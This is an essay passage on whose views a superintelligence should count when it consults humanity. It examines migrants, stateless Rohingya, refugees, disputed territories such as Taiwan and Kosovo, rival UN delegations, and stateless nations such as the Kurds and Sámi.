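Migrants such as the Kenyan engineer in Toronto may keep a vote in a country they left long ago while having none in the country whose laws they live under. This can affect most of a population. In the United Arab Emirates, 8.2 million of the roughly 11 million people are migrants, and very few migrants ever become citizens.

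More than half of the people without proof of identity are children whose births nobody registered. As adults, they may struggle to prove where they were born and to whom, and therefore their nationality. In sub-Saharan Africa about one adult in five has no official identity document, and in Niger men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one. A superintelligence could not easily reach people without identification by phone, since about 41 per cent of the adults among them say they can't buy a SIM card, according to the World Bank.

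Some people whose citizenship is undisputed still have no vote. Most of Puerto Rico's 3.2 million residents are American citizens, but they cannot vote for president while they live there. Canada barred citizens who had lived abroad for more than five years from voting until its Supreme Court ruled against this in 2019. The 2.3 billion people in closed autocracies have no meaningful national vote. If the designers told each state to consult its voters, exclusions like these would carry over. The designers could avoid many of these exclusions by telling each state to consult every adult citizen.

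Dual citizens create the opposite error, because they appear on two lists. Suppose 150 million people vote on a plan, with 74 million in favour and 76 million against. If 3 million of the supporters hold two citizenships and vote twice, the plan passes by 77 million to 76 million. The UN's migration figures do not show how many people hold two citizenships, so this error is hard to estimate. It would probably favour people who can afford to move abroad or to buy a second citizenship, which some states sell.

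Designers could make dual citizens choose one list, or count each of their votes as half a vote. Either rule works only if someone can compare the lists. Comparing them would be harmless for most people, but it could show a persecuting government where its exiles now live.

### Why the totals overlap and statelessness is undercounted

The categories in the table overlap, so adding their figures would not show how many people a count by citizenship would miss. For example, a woman from Myanmar's Rohingya minority who lives in a camp in Bangladesh is stateless, a refugee and a migrant, and may also have no official proof of identity, so a simple sum could count her four times.

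War or persecution forced about 52 million of the world's migrants, or one in six, abroad. About 1.6 million of the reported stateless people are also displaced. Someone can be both a refugee and internally displaced. About 70 per cent of the 2 million people displaced inside Gaza at the end of 2025 were already Palestine refugees, and UNHCR counts them only once in its total of 117.8 million displaced people. That total had not changed by April 2026, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026).

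UN DESA identifies migrants by country of birth where it can, and uses citizenship only where data on birthplace are missing. Its count includes a person born in Kenya who has been Canadian for thirty years, but not someone born in Switzerland to foreign parents who still lacks Swiss citizenship. The number of people living in a country that has not made them citizens could therefore be higher or lower than UN DESA's mid-2024 estimate of 304 million migrants. The *World Migration Report 2026* from IOM, the UN's migration agency, still uses that estimate.

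Statelessness is the hardest of these conditions to measure. UNHCR's estimate of 4.5 million stateless people uses data from only 100 countries, and some countries with known stateless populations report nothing. A government that denies people citizenship has little reason to publish their number, and stateless people may lack papers and avoid officials. The estimate does include people of undetermined nationality, who have no proof of nationality but may have a claim to one. Some of them will turn out to be citizens of a country, but UNHCR still thinks the true number of stateless people is probably much higher.

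The reported number of stateless people can rise just because officials register people who were already there. In 2025 Bangladesh decided to let recently arrived Rohingya stay in its camps and receive aid. Officials then recorded the biometrics of 136,500 of them, most of whom had arrived in 2024 and 2025, and the country's reported stateless population rose. In Thailand the total has barely changed for several years, because officials keep registering more stateless people while giving nationality to others.

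The reported figure also leaves out most of the 6 million Palestine refugees, since it includes only 1.6 million displaced people, most of them Rohingya. Many Palestine refugees in Jordan are Jordanian citizens, while the status of others depends on whether one recognises a Palestinian state, which is a dispute about sovereignty as well as nationality.

### How Myanmar removed the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. About 1.8 million of them are stateless, which is 41 per cent of the reported world total, and 1.2 million of those live as refugees in Bangladesh.

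The Rohingya lost their place among Myanmar's citizens in stages. After independence in 1948, many had identity papers and voted. A 1982 law reserved automatic full citizenship mainly for ethnic groups that the state considered to have settled in the country before 1823, and the government left the Rohingya off its list of these groups. Many could still vote in 2010 with temporary cards. In the 2014 census, officials refused to record anyone as Rohingya, and about 1.1 million people in Rakhine State went uncounted. The government cancelled the temporary cards in 2015, before that year's election.

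In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention. This was the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court found decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts.

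A superintelligence that relied on Myanmar's list of citizens in 2015 would have found almost no Rohingya on it. Myanmar would have broken no rule by leaving them out, because the system would have let each state say who its people were. If the superintelligence treated humanity as the sum of what the states report, it could defer perfectly to "humanity" without ever learning what a person left out by every state wanted.

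A government could also remove people to win a vote. In the hypothetical vote on cooling the planet, Corvia's citizens opposed the plan by 11 million to 9 million. If the government declared 2.5 million of the opponents to be foreigners, the remaining citizens would favour the plan by 9 million to 8.5 million, and Corvia's bloc would change sides. In a worldwide count, removing the same people would eliminate 2.5 million votes but leave all the others unchanged. A government therefore has more to gain from removing a fairly small number of people when votes are counted in blocs.

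If the bloc's weight depends on how many people live in the country, Corvia could even keep the weight of the people it had removed. The original US Constitution had this flaw. It counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholding states extra seats for people who could not vote. To avoid this, designers would have to base a state's weight on the number of people it consults.

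Designers could also forbid a state to take anyone off its list until another state had added them. This would protect people who are on a list when the system starts, but not the Rohingya, who were removed earlier. Designers could instead restore anyone whose family had lost citizenship since some past date. The Rohingya would be included if that date were 1980 but not if it were 2000, and every government that had expelled people would have a stake in the choice.

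Waiting for a court to correct the list would be slow. Gambia brought its case against Myanmar in 2019, seven years before the judgment. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that Myanmar cannot appeal. But the government still maintains the list, and it has called the ruling unfair, as AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports.

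### The right to have rights

Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish philosopher who was stateless for more than a decade, wrote about statelessness in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Since the eighteenth century, declarations had promised everyone certain rights just for being human. Between the world wars, European governments took citizenship away from large numbers of people, who could then appeal only to their humanity. Human rights were meant for exactly this situation, but no authority would protect them.

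Arendt suggested that we can tell whether someone has been pushed outside the law by asking whether committing a small crime would improve their position. A stateless person might be held in an internment camp without having done anything, and no court would hear the case. If the same person were arrested for theft, they would get a lawyer and a trial.

Arendt concluded from this that there is a more basic right than the familiar ones, a "right to have rights", which is the right to belong to an organised community that judges people by what they do and think. Stateless people in a camp could still hold whatever opinions they liked, but they had lost a place in the world where those opinions made any difference. A Rohingya refugee with a view on cooling the planet would be in the same position if a superintelligence listened only to states and their citizens.

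Arendt's argument partly supports keeping states. If rights depend on belonging to a community that will enforce them, citizenship is the most valuable thing a stateless person can be given, and a vote on AI is a poor substitute. Arendt thought humanity would have to guarantee the right to have rights, but doubted that it could. She thought an organised humanity might one day decide, by majority vote, that it would be better off without some of its members.

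The majority could outvote stateless people even if the designers' lists included all of them. The reported stateless population is about one person in 1,800, so its votes would almost never change the result of a worldwide count. Including stateless people would treat them as equals and let the superintelligence learn what they want, but protecting them from the majority would require limits on what the majority may decide.

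### What exiles and residents can claim

In a chapter of Bowman's collection, the political theorist Ashwini Vasanthakumar asks what say people should have in a country that forced them to leave. Vasanthakumar's answer builds on Rainer Bauböck's "stakeholder principle", which gives a say to people whose freedom and wellbeing are linked to how a political community fares. Bauböck used the principle to assess whether citizens abroad should vote. Vasanthakumar extends it to exiles who are no longer citizens, and to forms of influence other than voting.

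Exiles can have three kinds of interest at stake. Some have a basic interest in political status, because they live in camps or without papers and cannot plan a life until they belong somewhere. Others own homes, land or businesses that may have been seized when they left. Many also have what Vasanthakumar calls an identitarian interest, because their sense of who they are depends on a community in their home country that they left against their will.

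How much say exiles should have depends on the decision and their interest in it. Vasanthakumar's main example is the Tamils of Sri Lanka, some of whom stayed through the civil war, while others live precariously in India or have settled in rich countries. In talks on whether to accept self-government within Sri Lanka instead of independence, those who live there and those who may have to return should have the most say, and a Tamil with a secure life in London should have less. All of them should have an equal say in how to commemorate the war, because that decision concerns a shared identity.

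Settled exiles might object that they suffered too, and that giving them a smaller say rewards the state for driving them out. Vasanthakumar replies that past wrongs call for acknowledgement, compensation and the return of lost citizenship, but that a say in a decision should reflect what people now have at stake in it. *Myanmar* (Velez, 2026) reports one call for redress of past wrongs, the International Commission of Jurists' call for reparations for the Rohingya, which would not replace giving them a say in whether and how they return.

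Vasanthakumar thinks distance from the fighting is just as likely to make exiles reckless as to give them the clearer judgment they might claim, since other people would suffer the consequences of their refusal to compromise. Exiles can't earn a say by sending money home either, because nobody should be able to buy one.

If a superintelligence were deciding how to rebuild Rakhine State, this argument would give Rohingya in the Bangladeshi camps about as much say as Rakhine's current residents. But the argument was not meant as a design for elections, and it would be hard to turn into one because someone would have to assess how large a stake each exile has in each question. Decisions about the atmosphere would not require assessing people's ties to a homeland, because refugees breathe the same air as everyone else.

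The principle that everyone subject to a law should have a vote is based on coercion rather than attachment to a country, as is Abizadeh's argument about border controls. On this view, a foreigner who has lived under a country's laws for fifteen years has as good a claim to vote there as a citizen.

Vasanthakumar points out that this principle can extend further than its supporters expect. States apply some of their laws abroad, and they can restrict outsiders' freedom without passing a law. In the same collection, Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius consider and reject several ways to define who is subject to a law. These difficulties mostly disappear if a superintelligence enforces a rule everywhere. Citizenship can still help locate people, but lacking it would not be a reason to leave someone out.

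### Counting people where they live

The simplest change is for each state to list everyone who lives in its territory. A state could include any adult, of any nationality, who had been there for twelve months, the usual threshold in migration statistics. Tourists would be counted at home. Most refugees, migrants and stateless people would be on a list, and dual citizens would normally be on only one, since most people have one main home.

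How much difference this would make depends on how the votes are counted. In a worldwide count of individuals, the Kenyan engineer's vote has the same effect from Toronto as from Nairobi. If each country votes as a bloc, that vote moves from Kenya's total to Canada's. In the Emirates, millions of Indian, Pakistani and other migrants would decide how the country voted, and its government would probably refuse to take part on those terms.

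A residence rule would also let a government remove people from its list by deporting them. About 1.9 million Afghan refugees returned home in 2025, mostly because Iran and Pakistan had adopted harsher policies, and UNHCR considers most of the returns involuntary. Some of the returnees were born in Iran or Pakistan. The rule would have moved them to the Taliban's list within days of their crossing the border.

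People in a country illegally have good reason to stay off any list the police might see. A government that wanted a complete list would have to promise that immigration officers could not use it, and migrants would have to believe the promise. Some governments do not count their migrants at all. Of the 233 countries and areas in UN DESA's data, 32 had no source since 2010 on how many migrants they had.

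People without documents would need another way to show where they live. Neighbours could vouch for them, as some countries allow when voters register. Officials could also record fingerprints to stop anyone from registering twice. A superintelligence could check people's claims for inconsistencies, but the final decision would have to rest with someone they could challenge.

### A vote in the host state

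Being on a list would do little for refugees if the host government then voted on everyone's behalf. To influence a government that acts as a principal, they would need to vote in its elections.

Becoming a citizen is the usual way to get that vote, and it is slow. At the end of 2025, 24.9 million refugees were in what UNHCR calls protracted situations, meaning at least five years in exile with no solution in sight. That year, the 29 countries that reported figures gave citizenship or permanent residence to 93,500 refugees, or about one for every 270 people in such situations. In eastern and southern Africa, the median time spent as a refugee or asylum-seeker is nearly 16 years. UNHCR describes a man named William who fled Angola for Zambia when he was seven. He is now 60, and neither country recognises his children as its own.

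Host governments could let refugees vote before they become citizens, but many would resist. In Chad, refugees are about 7 per cent of the population, which is enough to decide a close election. Governments might also close their borders to avoid creating new voters. Low- and middle-income countries already host 68 per cent of refugees, so the burden of the rule would fall mainly on them.

A narrower right might be easier to accept. The host could let refugees vote only on questions for the superintelligence, on the same day and at the same polling stations as its citizens, without giving them a say in its own government. This would work well if individual votes went straight into a worldwide total. If the host voted as a bloc, however, refugees would usually be a small minority of its voters. The Rohingya are about 0.7 per cent of the people in Bangladesh, so their wishes would have almost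 no effect on Bangladesh's single vote.

### A constituency for people no state represents

Designers could instead treat these people as a constituency of their own, alongside the states. Its size would depend on who could join. Refugees, asylum-seekers and stateless people total 53.7 million, counting only once the roughly 1.4 million stateless people who are also refugees abroad. Including internally displaced people raises the total to about 120.7 million, also without double counting.

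The table compares these groups with national populations from Worldometer's *population by country*. Its proportional weights use a world population of 8.3 billion, from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). If the 193 UN members and the new constituency each had one vote, there would be 194 votes.

| Who belongs | People | UN members with more people | Weight with equal votes | Weight by population |
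|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless people only | 4.5 million | 126 | 0.52% | 0.05% |
| Refugees in protracted situations only | 24.9 million | 58 | 0.52% | 0.30% |
| Refugees, asylum-seekers and stateless people | 53.7 million | 28 | 0.52% | 0.65% |
| The same, plus internally displaced people | 120.7 million | 12 | 0.52% | 1.5% |

The reported stateless people alone outnumber the population of each of 67 UN members, all of which have a vote in the General Assembly. If Croatia should have a seat because it has a people to represent, there must be some other reason to refuse stateless people one. The whole constituency, with 53.7 million people, would rank between Colombia and Sudan in population. If the 2.8 million refugees in Colombia were counted only in the new constituency, it would be larger than Colombia.

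One vote in 194 would give these people little power, though their delegate could make proposals and bargain. Their lack of a common life would be a larger problem. Song and Miller defended states because citizens share institutions and can form shifting alliances. A Venezuelan in Bogotá, a Sudanese family in Chad and a Rohingya teacher in Bangladesh share little beyond their lack of a usable state. The Rohingya would be only about 3 per cent of the 53.7 million, so a delegate casting a single bloc vote could ignore them as thoroughly as Bangladesh's delegate would. The constituency would represent its members much better if it reported how many voted each way.

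Someone would also have to decide who belonged to the constituency. If membership required refugee status, governments would control it, because they made 98 per cent of the 1.7 million substantive decisions on individual asylum claims in 2025. The share that granted protection fell from 55 per cent to 43 per cent in a year, partly because most EU countries had paused decisions on Syrians, whose claims used to succeed more often. A pause by the German government could therefore keep people out of the constituency.

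People could instead choose whether to vote with their state or with the unrepresented. An Afghan exile would probably leave the Taliban's voter list, while a Ukrainian refugee might stay on Ukraine's. In a worldwide count, nobody would gain a vote by switching, so there would be little reason to screen those who switched, beyond checking that no one voted twice. The choice would have to be secret, since a government might punish the relatives of anyone who left its list.

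A permanent constituency could also make it easier for governments to leave people stateless. Myanmar's government could say that the Rohingya did not need its citizenship because they already had representation. States are making slow progress on statelessness. About 46,100 stateless people gained a nationality or had one confirmed in 2025, and North Macedonia resolved its last known cases from the break-up of Yugoslavia. People should therefore leave the constituency when a state accepts them as citizens, and joining it should never count as giving up a claim to citizenship.

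### UNHCR as a guardian

An organisation could vote on behalf of these people until they could do so themselves. UNHCR is the obvious choice because it has a mandate to protect refugees and reduce statelessness, and it runs a registration system. At the end of 2025, that system held records of 6.4 million refugees and asylum-seekers in eastern and southern Africa alone.

In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius proposes something similar for future people, with "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests. Refugees, unlike future people, can be asked what they want. UNHCR could safely assume that refugees do not want governments to send them back to danger. But it has no particular insight into whether they want to cool the planet, and refugees could not dismiss UNHCR if it guessed wrong.

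UNHCR also depends on states. Governments sit on its executive committee and provide most of its money. Funding cuts in 2025 closed a school that one of its partners ran for Rohingya children in Malaysia. A guardian in that position would find it hard to vote against its largest donors. Its mandate also excludes most Palestine refugees, who are the responsibility of a separate UN agency.

UNHCR would be better suited to keeping the register and running the ballot, with refugees casting their own votes, but collecting their data would still carry a risk. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar personal data that UNHCR had helped to collect from Rohingya refugees, and that many of the refugees had not knowingly agreed to this. UNHCR said it had explained the purpose and obtained consent. A register for a superintelligence should hold only the data needed to stop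 people from voting twice, and no government should be able to read it.

UNHCR can run a ballot only where the local government lets it work. It could probably reach most of the Rohingya in Bangladesh, where it already registers them. About 520,000 stateless people still live in Myanmar, and UNHCR would need permission to consult them from the government that denies them citizenship.

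## Disputed territories and nations without a state

Taiwan has an excellent population register, and its population was 23,224,721 at the end of August 2026, according to Taipei Times' *Population declines for the 32nd month in a row* (2026). But Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so a superintelligence that consulted only UN members would not ask for that register and might leave out the people on it. Designers who want to start with existing states need to know which states exist, and governments disagree about that.

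### Which states exist

International lawyers have two main theories of how an entity becomes a state. Under the declaratory theory, it does so by having certain features, whether or not other states recognise it. The usual source is the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), which lists four criteria: population, territory, government and the capacity for foreign relations. Article 3 adds that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognise it.

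Applying the Montevideo criteria requires judgement about how much control a government needs and how settled its borders must be. Vijai Kumar (2024) criticises them as rigid in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*. The criteria also leave out how a government got its territory, so a conqueror who held on for long enough could create a state. International law now discourages this by requiring governments not to recognise territory taken by force. Northern Cyprus has a population, a territory and a government, but it exists because Turkey invaded in 1974, and only Turkey recognises it.

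Under the constitutive theory, whether an entity is a state depends on who recognises it, so Kosovo is a state to Germany but not to Spain. The designers would need a single rule, perhaps that an entity counts as a state if most states recognise it. But to apply this rule they must already know whose recognition counts, which is the boundary problem with states in place of voters. If they started with only Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria, three Russian-backed breakaway territories that recognise one another, all three would qualify.

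The designers could avoid this circularity by using the UN's membership list, which already exists. But a new member needs the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The United States vetoed Palestine's application in April 2024, although 12 of the council's 15 members supported it. Adopting the UN's list would therefore let any of those five governments prevent the superintelligence from hearing from a new state.

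The table shows the results of several tests on five disputed cases. For Western Sahara, the candidate is the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which the Polisario Front, an independence movement, proclaimed in 1976.

| Test | Taiwan | Palestine | Kosovo | Somaliland | Western Sahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a UN member | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is a UN member or observer state | No | Yes | No | No | No |
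| At least one UN member recognises it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most UN members recognise it | No | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Meets the Montevideo criteria | Probably | Disputed | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

The UN has 193 members and two observer states, Palestine and the Holy See. Adding every other entity that at least one UN member treats as a state brings the total to just over 200. The number of countries that recognize a state can itself be disputed. Kosovo's government claims well over 100, but Serbia says that many of those have since withdrawn recognition.

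### Who would count whom

The next table adds the occupied parts of Ukraine. The populations of Somaliland and occupied Ukraine are rough estimates, because nobody has been able to carry out an independent census in either.

| Territory | People | Status in late 2026 | Likely result if only UN members kept lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 23.2 million | Governs itself outside the UN | China claims them but cannot poll them |
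| Palestine | About 5.5 million | UN observer state | Most appear on no list |
| Kosovo | About 1.6 million | Partly recognised | Serbia lists some Serbs and few Albanians |
| Somaliland | 4 to 6 million | Partly recognised | Somalia claims them but cannot poll most of them |
| Western Sahara | About 600,000, plus some 170,000 refugees in Algeria | Awaiting self-determination | Morocco lists those it governs and misses the refugees |
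| Occupied Ukraine | Perhaps 5 million | Under Russian control | Russia and Ukraine both claim them |

Together these territories have roughly 41 million people, about half a per cent of humanity. Their residents would rarely decide a worldwide vote, but they outnumber the population of most UN member states.

Beijing holds that the "one-China principle", under which Taiwan is part of China, represents an international consensus, according to Global Times' *China commends Honduras for rejecting Taiwan's false claims*. Only 12 governments have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). China already listed Taiwan's population in its 2020 census results, using Taiwan's own figures, and its national legislature has 13 seats for "Taiwan Province", though the island's voters do not elect their occupants.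 If states' votes depended on the populations they claimed, China could gain about 1.6 per cent more weight without consulting anyone in Taiwan.

Palestine has much wider recognition, from 157 UN members by September 2025, but less control over its own population register. The Palestinian Authority issues identity documents in the West Bank, but Israel controls changes to the underlying register there and in Gaza. Israel does not treat most of these people as citizens, so they would be missing from Israel's list and from any list the UN compiled by asking only its members. Roughly 400,000 Palestinians in East Jerusalem are residents under Israeli law, and the Palestinian statistics office also counts Palestinians in the city, so a count by residence could include many of them twice. Israeli settlers in the West Bank would appear on both Israel's list of citizens and a Palestinian list of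 everyone living in the territory.

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. Serbia claims the whole territory but left it out of its 2022 census. Many Serbs in northern Kosovo boycotted Kosovo's own census in 2024. If Serbia kept the only list of voters, most of Kosovo's Albanians would have no vote. If both governments kept lists, Serbs who hold both citizenships could vote twice.

Somaliland has governed itself since it broke away from Somalia in 1991, and has used iris scans to register voters. Israel and Somaliland recognised each other on 26 December 2025, according to Somaliland Sun's *Somaliland:Israel Presents Credentials to Somaliland and Begins Building Its New Embassy* (2026). Israel National News' *Historic first* (2026) describes the Israeli envoy who arrived last autumn as the first ambassador from any sovereign state to the territory. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel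 promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't* reports that when Israel then held elections, Somaliland's leaders worried that a new government might treat them less favourably. It would be strange if several million Somalilanders could gain or lose their voice in a superintelligence's decisions because of an election in Israel. Somaliland's borders are also uncertain in practice, since local forces that favour union with Somalia drove its army out of the eastern town of Las Anod in 2023.

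The UN has already tried and failed to decide who should vote in Western Sahara. Morocco took over most of the territory after Spain left in 1975 and fought the Polisario Front until a ceasefire in 1991. The UN then planned a referendum on independence. Its officials started from a 1974 Spanish census, which had found about 74,000 people, and interviewed nearly 200,000 applicants who said they belonged to the territory. They accepted about 86,000. Both sides understood that the list of voters would probably determine the result. Some 130,000 appeals followed, most from people Morocco supported, and the vote has never taken place.

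The occupied parts of Ukraine are a clear case of two states claiming the same people. Russia says it annexed Crimea in 2014 and four more regions in 2022, though it did not control all of their territory. It has pressed residents to take Russian passports, while Ukraine still regards them as Ukrainian citizens. If both states reported these people's opinions, the superintelligence would count them twice, possibly with opposite answers. Russia's official population total includes Crimea, so weighting states by population would give Russia more influence as a result of the annexation.

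### Two ambassadors for one seat

Even when everyone agrees that a state exists, two bodies may claim to be its government. Each year, UN members send letters naming their delegates to the General Assembly. A nine-member Credentials Committee examines the letters and reports to the Assembly, which makes the final decision. If the committee receives competing claims, it can recommend one side or postpone its decision. UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* explains that a postponement leaves the current ambassadors in place.

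Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, but that government's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, kept the country's UN seat and now represents the opposition. In September 2026 the military-backed government, which wants to replace him with a former colonel, called him illegitimate (The Jakarta Post, *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*, 2026). The UN credentials committee deferred its decision again on 2 December, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). In Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 organisations welcome the outcome as a principled decision that reflects the will of Myanmar's peoples. But the deferral doesn't commit the committee's members to that view. They include the United States, China and Russia, which can agree to wait without agreeing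 on who should govern Myanmar.

The committee has also deferred a decision on Afghanistan every year since the Taliban took power in 2021. Just Security's *A System Working* (2026), by Afghanistan's pre-Taliban ambassador in Geneva, defends the deferrals as the main obstacle to international recognition of the Taliban. Only Russia has formally recognised them. A diplomat appointed by the previous government still holds the seat in New York, but the General Assembly took away Afghanistan's voting rights in 2024 because of the mission's financial problems, leaving the country's 40 million or more people without a vote there.

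The same thing happened the last time the Taliban ruled. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the ambassador of the government they had toppled remained at the UN from 1996 to 2001. The UN's Credentials Committee first deferred its decision after two letters challenged that ambassador's credentials. The UN's chief lawyer advised that neither letter met the Assembly's formal requirements, according to the United Nations' *Credentials Committee Defers Decision on Afghanistan* (1996).

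Libya's rebels were more successful in 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi was still at large. The committee recommended seating their National Transitional Council. Angola, on behalf of southern African states, proposed a delay, but the Assembly rejected it by 107 votes to 22, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations. UN bodies can also leave a seat empty. The Food and Agriculture Organization's conference left Myanmar's seat empty in June 2021 while it waited for guidance from New York, according to a document from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

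All of these choices would be worse if the ambassador gave instructions to a superintelligence. Accepting the military government's envoy would reward a coup, and an empty seat would leave everyone in Myanmar without a representative. Kyaw Moe Tun may well be closer to what most people there want, but the opposition cannot organise a free vote in areas the army controls, and its claim to speak for them rests on an increasingly dated election from 2020. The UN can postpone the question because little depends on the answer. A superintelligence that had to act before the rival governments agreed would have to choose one of them or act without instructions from either.

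Counting individuals would remove the need to choose an ambassador, but somebody would still have to reach the voters. The Taliban control Afghanistan's territory, and a law they passed in 2024 makes it an offence for a woman's voice to be heard outside the home. A poll they ran would probably leave out women, who are nearly half of the country's adults.

### Nations that borders divide

The Kurds, an estimated 30 to 40 million people living mostly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, have no state and therefore no seat of their own. After the First World War, the victorious powers provided for a possible Kurdish state in the Treaty of Sèvres (1920), then dropped it in the Treaty of Lausanne three years later. The Kurds are a minority in all four countries, so if each country cast its votes as a bloc, they could be outvoted in every one. A worldwide count of individual votes would include Kurds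 wherever they lived, as long as the four governments listed everyone. Governments have not always done so. In 1962, Syria used a special census in one province to strip about 120,000 Kurds of citizenship.

Iraq's Kurds have their own regional parliament and government. In 2017 they held a referendum in which 93 per cent voted for independence, but Iraq's government rejected the result and sent troops to retake disputed areas. The regional authorities could probably run a poll for a superintelligence quite well, but they could not represent Kurds in Turkey or Iran, who have never elected them.

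Indigenous peoples, who number perhaps 476 million worldwide, also often live across state borders or entirely within states that others founded. The Sámi, who number around 80,000 or more, live in northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have an elected Sámi parliament with its own electoral roll. Sámi voters are also citizens, so they vote in national elections. A superintelligence could ask the Sámi parliaments about reindeer herding or a mine on grazing land, and count Sámi people through the national registers on global questions. But adding the Sámi rolls to the national ones in a worldwide count would count the same people twice.

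The electoral rolls for the Sámi parliaments raise a small version of the boundary problem. To join Norway's roll, a person must consider themselves Sámi and have either a parent on the roll or a family connection to a Sámi language, as far back as a great-grandparent. In 2015, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ordered the country's Sámi parliament to add to its roll 93 people it had rejected. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 2019 that the ruling violated the Sámi's rights by weakening their ability to determine their own membership. If a government could add voters to a minority's roll, those voters might eventually outvote the minority in its own parliament.

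The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, supports the committee's conclusion. Article 33 gives Indigenous peoples the right to determine their own membership. They also have a right to self-determination, including self-government in their internal and local affairs, and may keep their own political institutions while taking full part in the life of the state. They may take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose themselves. Before a state adopts laws or measures that may affect them, it must consult those representatives in good faith to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent". Peoples divided by borders may maintain contact and cooperation across them.

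The declaration isn't legally binding in itself and doesn't define who is Indigenous. Under Article 46, nothing in it authorises anyone to break up an existing state. Governments also disagree about whether the duty to seek consent amounts to a veto. A defender of states could therefore accept the whole declaration without giving the Sámi a vote alongside Norway and Sweden, but could not treat Norway's answer on a Sámi question as automatically the Sámi's answer.

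### When a group may leave its state

If states have their own votes, a group that wants a voice has a strong reason to become a state. Designers who accept new states therefore need a view of when secession is justified. The philosopher Allen Buchanan's *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) treats unilateral secession as a remedy for injustice, somewhat like a right to revolt. In his view, a group may leave without its state's consent if the state commits massive violations of basic human rights, has unjustly annexed the group's territory, or persistently breaks an agreement to give it autonomy. States can also agree to let a region leave, as Sweden did with Norway in 1905.

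Other philosophers, including Harry Beran and Christopher Heath Wellman, base the right to secede on choice. On such views, a majority in a region may leave even a just state under certain conditions. Wellman's main condition is that both the new state and what remains of the old one can still do the things that justify having a state. The argument is that political self-determination has value in itself. People don't usually have to prove mistreatment before leaving a club or a marriage, and by the same reasoning, a region that could govern itself well shouldn't have to prove it before leaving a state.

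Buchanan objects that a right to secede based on choice gives governments bad incentives. A government that fears secession might refuse to create regional parliaments, since they help a region organise and leave. A rich region could also threaten to secede whenever it lost a vote. Under the remedial theory, a state can keep its territory by treating its people decently. This incentive would matter even more under a voting rule that gave a state extra votes for splitting in two.

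The choice theory also needs a way to decide where to hold the vote. In Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, 49.4 per cent voted yes. A few days earlier the Cree, an Indigenous people in northern Quebec, had held their own referendum, in which about 96 per cent voted to stay with Canada. If a yes majority had entitled Quebec to leave Canada, the same principle would seem to entitle the Cree to leave Quebec. Beran accepts this and would let each area vote in turn, so long as secession remains workable. But even smaller voting areas cannot separate everyone in mixed towns.

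Buchanan's theory avoids holding a vote to decide who votes, but someone must still judge each claim to secede. Kosovo has a strong remedial claim because Serbian forces drove out hundreds of thousands of Albanians in 1999. Somaliland can cite the Somali government's bombing of its main city, Hargeisa, in 1988, as well as *uti possidetis*, since its claimed borders are those of a former British colony. Serbia and Somalia dispute these claims. Another drawback is that a peaceful region with a lasting majority for independence and no great grievance may leave only if its state agrees. The theory also fits Taiwan poorly, because the People's Republic of China accuses the island of separatism but has never governed it.

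If states are only registers, none of this affects how the designers count people. A Kosovar has one vote whether Kosovo is independent, part of Serbia, or something in between. The designers could let that person answer a question about the atmosphere without deciding between Buchanan and Wellman. Governments would also have less reason to fear that recognising a new state would reduce their influence over the superintelligence.

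### Counting people without deciding who owns the land

The simplest remedy is to ask everyone where they live and state that the count has no bearing on sovereignty. International organisations already use similar arrangements. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", so members could trade with it under common rules without agreeing that it was a state. Since 2012 Kosovo has taken part in some regional meetings with an asterisk beside its name and a footnote that the designation does not prejudge its status. A superintelligence could similarly ask for results from the "Taiwan polling area".

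Beijing might still object that the name implied too much, and Taipei that it implied too little, but they would be arguing about a label rather than 23 million votes. This approach works best where a local authority keeps a good register and people can vote safely, which is true of Taiwan and largely true of Kosovo. It works much less well in occupied territory. Russia could move its own citizens into Crimea before the count, and Ukrainians who had fled would not be counted there. This would matter little in a worldwide total, provided that each person was counted once somewhere, but it could decide a local question, such as how to rebuild Mariupol. People who had fled would need a say in such questions too, as exiles from Rakhine State would in decisions about their home.

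People could instead name the constituency they belong to. Someone in Crimea might choose Ukraine, a Kurd in Turkey might choose a Kurdish list, and a Sámi reindeer herder might want the Sámi parliament to collect their answer. If every vote goes into the same total, people can be free to choose any constituency, as long as officials can detect duplicates and governments cannot see who chose what. The choices also provide useful information about people whom official statistics ignore.

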